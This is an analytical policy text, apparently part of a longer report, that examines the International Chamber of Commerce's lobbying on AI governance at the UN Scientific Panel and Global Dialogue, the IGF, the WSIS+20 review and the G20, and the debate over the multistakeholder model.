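Some of the ICC's positions were already in UN documents, so a match between its requests and the final text does not show that the requests caused it. The phrase about governments and stakeholders came from the Compact. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), published in February before the zero draft, proposed non-binding outputs and a Panel that would draw on existing initiatives. ICC (2025) welcomed both ideas in its draft reply that March. So in April the ICC was partly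 asking for a return to language that governments had already accepted or discussed.

Other groups made the same requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, spoke at a UN consultation on 18 February. *CCIA Remarks on Modalities for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI* (Delsol, 2025) endorsed the ICC's comments and called for the Panel to synthesise existing research and include people from industry. CCIA (2025) later proposed adding "building on existing research" to the zero draft.

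Some of the ICC's usual critics agreed with it too. On 4 April, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, five other civil society organisations and three academics and policy researchers wrote to the two countries leading the talks. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), they also objected to calling the Dialogue "intergovernmental" and opposed using it to negotiate further regulation. But they wanted protection from companies as well as governments, and asked for strong safeguards against "corporate capture" of the Panel.

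If matches between requests and outcomes proved influence, these organisations could claim at least as much as the ICC. They asked that Panel members keep disclosing their interests after appointment, and the resolution requires it. They found the relationship between the two proposed committees unclear, and governments merged the committees. They objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and suggested Geneva, where it took place, although governments kept a launch event in New York.

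The requests that failed are more informative. The ICC asked for references to intellectual property, which neither CCIA nor the civil society groups requested, and did not get them. It also failed to get guaranteed representation for each sector in the working groups. The ICC succeeded mainly where others wanted the same thing or earlier UN texts already supported its position. It may well have helped change the wording as part of a broad group, since the changes came within weeks of the April comments, but the documents give little sign that it could persuade governments alone.

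### The Geneva meeting and the Guterres proposal

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Scientific Panel, whose members took office in February, prepared a preliminary report for it. Under the resolution, companies and civil society can take part in the plenary, but governments have their own high-level segment and the two Co-Chairs write the summary.

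The ICC's main public contribution was the joint business statement with its seven priorities for AI policy. The OECD also took part in the process, even though governments had left it out of the resolution. In its written input, the OECD offered to help make countries' approaches to AI governance compatible (OECD, 2026), which is much of what the ICC had wanted the OECD to do.

On its web page *Artificial intelligence*, the ICC describes itself as representing business at both the Dialogue and the Panel. This is reasonable for the Dialogue but misleading for the Panel, whose members the United Nations describes as independent of any government, company or institution. The ICC can offer them evidence, and the Panel may consult outside experts informally, but no member serves as a representative of business.

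The two civil society coalitions that addressed the Dialogue were more concerned about the power of the largest AI companies than about the ICC. The resolution contains some protection against undue influence. It sets rules on Panel members' interests and, unlike the June draft, requires that voluntary contributions to the two bodies, including those from companies, be public. But it does not require business groups to disclose who pays for their lobbying or who supports their statements, so the ICC could present a joint statement to the Dialogue without naming any signatories.

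In November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for AI with independent oversight. The ICC does not appear to have responded publicly. A common framework could reduce the conflicting national rules the ICC complains about. The ICC would find independent oversight harder to accept if the overseer had power over companies or governments. Its March 2025 draft said that the Panel should "inform, and not dictate, policymaking". Most respondents to its 2023 survey opposed regulation through the UN, though their views may have changed since.

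Governments will have an early chance to take up the idea in the 2027 talks on common understandings. The results will feed into the Compact's review in the General Assembly session that begins that September. At that session, governments may also decide whether to change or continue the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

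## What has the ICC sought at the IGF, in the WSIS review and from the G20?

At the IGF and in the WSIS+20 review, the ICC mainly defended the multistakeholder model. The General Assembly granted the ICC's largest request in December 2025 by making the IGF permanent. The ICC asked for much less on AI in the review, and its part in the G20's work on AI is hard to trace.

### Why the choice of forum matters

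The ICC prefers to discuss AI in forums that don't negotiate texts, as its comments on the Global Dialogue showed. Anastasiadou (2025) makes the same case for the IGF in *IGF 2025 Preparatory Meeting*, a set of slides for businesses thinking of attending.

This preference also suits the ICC because it has no vote in the General Assembly. At the IGF, a company's representative can debate a minister as an equal, without the risk that the meeting will impose a new obligation on the company. But governments can ignore what they hear, though Anastasiadou argues that the forum's outcomes still shape the direction of digital policy.

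By 2025, the ICC thought this arrangement was in danger. Anastasiadou warned that governments were increasingly working among themselves on emerging technologies and tended to treat the views of business and other groups as "an afterthought". The WSIS+20 review would also decide whether to renew the IGF's mandate. If the forum had closed, the ICC would have lost its most favourable setting at the UN just as governments were setting up new bodies on AI.

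### BASIS at the IGF

Before the annual meeting, BASIS publishes a guide to the positions it will take. The ICC's *IGF 2023* (2023) has six slogans, from "Keep it whole!" (avoid splitting up the internet) to "Keep it ours!" (preserve the multistakeholder model). In the section on AI, "Keep it trustworthy!", the ICC argued that generative AI had greatly increased the technology's power to do both good and harm, and that neglected risks would undermine the trust people need to adopt it.

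As a remedy, the ICC proposed wider use of existing principles, especially the OECD's. It did not ask for any law on AI, although elsewhere in the guide it told governments what it wanted from data policy and from the UN's cybercrime treaty.

BASIS ran four of the 355 sessions at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, including one on AI governance. The ICC's *Key takeaways from the Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023) summarises its request as "comprehensive, inclusive and interoperable AI policies", made with the involvement of all stakeholders. BASIS again held four sessions in Riyadh in 2024. According to the ICC's *How business shaped the Internet Governance Forum 2024* (2024), by then it wanted a risk-based approach to AI that built on existing frameworks. This request was more specific and matched the general statement on AI that the ICC had finished a few months earlier.

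BASIS also uses the forum to lobby governments in private. At the 2025 meeting in Norway, it held its first closed roundtable of senior officials and business leaders. Participants discussed AI governance, cybersecurity, children's safety online and the WSIS+20 review under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. ICC Norway's *A week at the Internet Governance Forum 2025* also describes separate meetings with Japan, the United States, the European Commission and the UN department that hosts the IGF's secretariat.

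The American delegation set out its priorities for the review. The European Commission described plans to simplify rules for smaller companies, including rules on AI. ICC Norway does not report what business asked for in return, so outsiders cannot compare these conversations with BASIS's public positions. Private meetings are normal at any large conference, but they fit poorly with the ICC's praise for the IGF as an open and transparent forum.

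The IGF has scheduled its 2026 meeting for 14 to 18 December in Nairobi, with the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility".

### The advisory group and the Leadership Panel

Companies also help run the forum. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, on which BASIS members have served, plans the annual programme. In 2022, the UN Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel of senior figures to give strategic advice, promote the forum and help raise money for it.

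In August 2022, the ICC announced that Maria Fernanda Garza, then its chair, would be one of the Panel's first members (ICC, 2022). The IGF lists Garza and the chief executive of e&, a telecoms group from the United Arab Emirates, in the two private-sector seats. Governments, civil society and the technical community also have two seats each, and two more go to distinguished people from outside these groups.

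The seat gave the ICC's leadership a second way to take part in the WSIS+20 review. Garza and two other members agreed to draft a summary of the Panel's recommendations as it prepared for the review, according to a meeting record from the IGF Leadership Panel. The Panel, like many others, wanted the IGF to become permanent. The diplomats leading the review then invited members of the Panel and the advisory group to form an informal "sounding board", which answered the diplomats' questions and held consultations. At one consultation, the ICC thanked the board for amplifying the views of non-governmental groups.

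Garza was one member of the IGF's mixed Leadership Panel, so the panel's recommendations are not ICC positions. Its *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) proposes that the 176 national, regional and youth forums linked to the IGF collect papers and hold consultations on AI, so that local views reach global discussions. This would bring more AI policy work into the kind of setting the ICC prefers.

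The Panel also raised money from companies. Private sources gave more than $500,000 to the secretariat's trust fund in 2025, and the Panel recommended a budget of about $3 million a year, funded by industry, other stakeholders and the UN. Under its rules, membership is unrelated to financial contributions, but a forum that needs corporate money has a reason to keep companies interested.

### What the ICC asked for in the WSIS+20 review

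In November 2024, the ICC submitted *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024) to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that follows up on the original summit. The ICC asked governments to renew and strengthen the IGF's mandate, regulate lightly, let data cross borders and encourage private investment. It mentioned AI when describing its own work but made no request about AI for the review.

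The ICC spoke at three online consultations in 2025, each time with a text titled *Statement by the International Chamber of Commerce* (2025). On 29 July, it asked governments to define more clearly the term "enabling environment", which the UN uses for laws and policies that help digital technology spread.

The second statement, on 14 November, responded to the first full draft, which the United Nations (2025) had issued a week earlier. The ICC focused on connectivity, enabling environments and the multistakeholder model. It welcomed the proposal to make the IGF permanent and called for financing that would support long-term investment. It did not mention AI by name but referred twice to "emerging technologies", once as a subject for talks on financing and once when praising the IGF.

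The draft had five paragraphs on AI, so the ICC could have commented on the subject. It also promised written comments, which may have covered AI. The omission is understandable because governments had settled the rules for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August, and the ICC had already made its main requests on AI in that process. The AI paragraphs in the WSIS draft were also mostly about training and research for developing countries and would have placed no new duties on companies.

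On 8 December, the ICC responded to a second draft and again did not mention AI. It objected that governments had removed references to "the effectiveness of certain approaches in promoting investment" and to stakeholders' role in developing standards. The second removal matters for AI because industry-led standards are central to the ICC's position on AI rules.

The ICC also worried that a proposed task force on paying for digital development could turn a practical discussion into a negotiation if it had to report to the General Assembly. It suggested the IGF or the WSIS Forum, an annual UN conference, as a better setting.

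### What governments adopted

The table compares the ICC's requests with the November draft and the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which governments adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025.

| Subject | ICC position | Draft of 7 November | Adopted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF | Renew and strengthen its mandate | Permanent forum | Permanent forum with a UN secretariat |
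| Enabling environment | Define it more clearly | General support for predictable and transparent rules | Adds a list that includes innovation, intellectual property and fair competition |
| Investment | Restore the reference to approaches that work | Reference included | Reference missing, but support for private investment remains |
| Standards | Restore the reference to stakeholders' participation | Reference included | Reference missing from the passage on innovation |
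| Task force on financing | Open to all stakeholders; not reporting to the General Assembly | Open to all stakeholders; reports to the General Assembly | Internal UN task force; reports to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development |
| AI | No request in the submission or the November and December statements | UN research programme and a fellowship for officials | UN agencies to map existing training and fill gaps, including through a fellowship and research programmes |

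The IGF's permanent status went further than the renewal the ICC had requested in 2024. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that permanent status had broad support among governments and a wide welcome from non-governmental groups, so the ICC was one of many supporters.

The ICC may be less pleased with two parts of the decision. Governments called on the IGF to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Depending on how the IGF organises it, the dialogue could resemble the separate track for governments that the ICC had opposed in the UN's AI dialogue. Governments also left the forum's funding unsettled and invited the Secretary-General to propose a solution during the Assembly session that ended in September 2026.

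The ICC got a mixed result on the task force. The task force will not report to the General Assembly, but it is now an internal UN body led by the International Telecommunication Union. It must build on the good practice of companies and others, but the resolution does not give them a seat on it. The ICC had offered to coordinate the private sector's contribution, so this is arguably a worse outcome for it than the November draft.

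The ICC would oppose little in the AI paragraphs, though they include little of what it had asked for elsewhere. Governments encouraged partnerships to give developing countries better access to training, computing power and open AI models, and to help small firms take part in the digital economy. These aims overlap with the ICC's 2025 paper on inclusive AI. But the paragraphs do not mention risk-based regulation, the OECD AI Principles or compatible national rules. Governments also "note" the Global Digital Compact's approaches to AI, which they would have reaffirmed under the November draft.

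Elsewhere in the resolution, governments recognised the need to "tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This wording is closer to the concerns of the ICC's critics than to anything in the ICC's own statements.

Garza spoke for the ICC at the adoption. The ICC welcomed the outcome and called for open and interoperable policies that support investment. AI became more prominent after the review. In July 2026, BASIS held a session at the WSIS Forum in Geneva, in the same week as the first Global Dialogue. The ICC's *Business Perspectives on Furthering the Outcomes of the WSIS+20 Review* (2026) recommends policies that encourage investment in AI, wider access to computing power and "structured engagement with business" across the UN. It also recommends measurable indicators of whether governments keep their commitments.

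### The dispute over the multistakeholder model

The main objection to the multistakeholder model is that it gives companies a say in public decisions, though nobody elected them. Voters cannot remove a trade association as they can a government. Companies can also afford to send more people to meetings than most campaign groups can, as with standards committees.

Brunkhorst and Martens of the Global Policy Forum raised a similar concern about the ICC's observer seat, and civil society groups raised one about the Scientific Panel, warning of "corporate capture".

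A company can also take part both directly and through the ICC. Digital Watch's *Report on WSIS+20 Open Consultations* (2025) lists speakers for both the ICC and Microsoft at the July consultation, and a Microsoft employee is a vice-chair of the ICC commission that writes its digital policy. The process was also open to the ICC's critics, and the same list includes the Global Digital Justice Forum, one of the coalitions that later criticised the dominance of large AI companies.

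The ICC replies, in part, that companies know what a rule would require in practice because they build and run much of the technology. In its 2024 submission, it argued that governments can produce timelier policies that leave more room for innovation when all the relevant groups take part. It added that an inclusive process "fosters legitimacy and credibility" and helps to avoid unintended consequences.

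Expertise is a good reason to consult companies, but it does not show that they should share in the decision. A government can take advice from a chemicals company without letting it help set pollution limits. The argument about legitimacy depends on who takes part. If civil society groups cannot afford to attend, or the important conversations happen in closed roundtables, calling a process multistakeholder adds little to its legitimacy.

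The objection has less force against the IGF, which makes no binding decisions, but it matters more if governments extend the model to bodies that do. At the 2023 forum, Garza said that the multistakeholder model should be "the rule, not the exception" in policy, regulation and law for digital technology. The ICC has not explained how companies' role should change when a discussion becomes a decision. The WSIS+20 outcome does not settle this either. In it, governments promised the "full involvement" of companies and others in internet governance, but "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase each side can interpret in its own way.

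Like companies, the groups that warned of corporate capture defend the model, and they opposed an "intergovernmental" AI dialogue. Their dispute with the ICC is therefore mostly about safeguards against corporate influence, whereas Brunkhorst and Martens objected to the privileged access itself.

### The G20 and the B20

The G20 matters to the ICC's case on AI mainly because in 2019 its members endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 includes China, India and other large economies outside the OECD, so its endorsement lets supporters present the principles as more than a Western project.

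The B20's recommendations are not ICC policy, even when ICC officers help to write them. The B20 has its own taskforces, and a business organisation in the country that holds the G20 presidency usually leads the process. John Denton's role in the B20 is in finance and infrastructure. It is unclear how much the ICC contributed to the B20's work on AI under the Brazilian, South African and US presidencies of 2024 to 2026.
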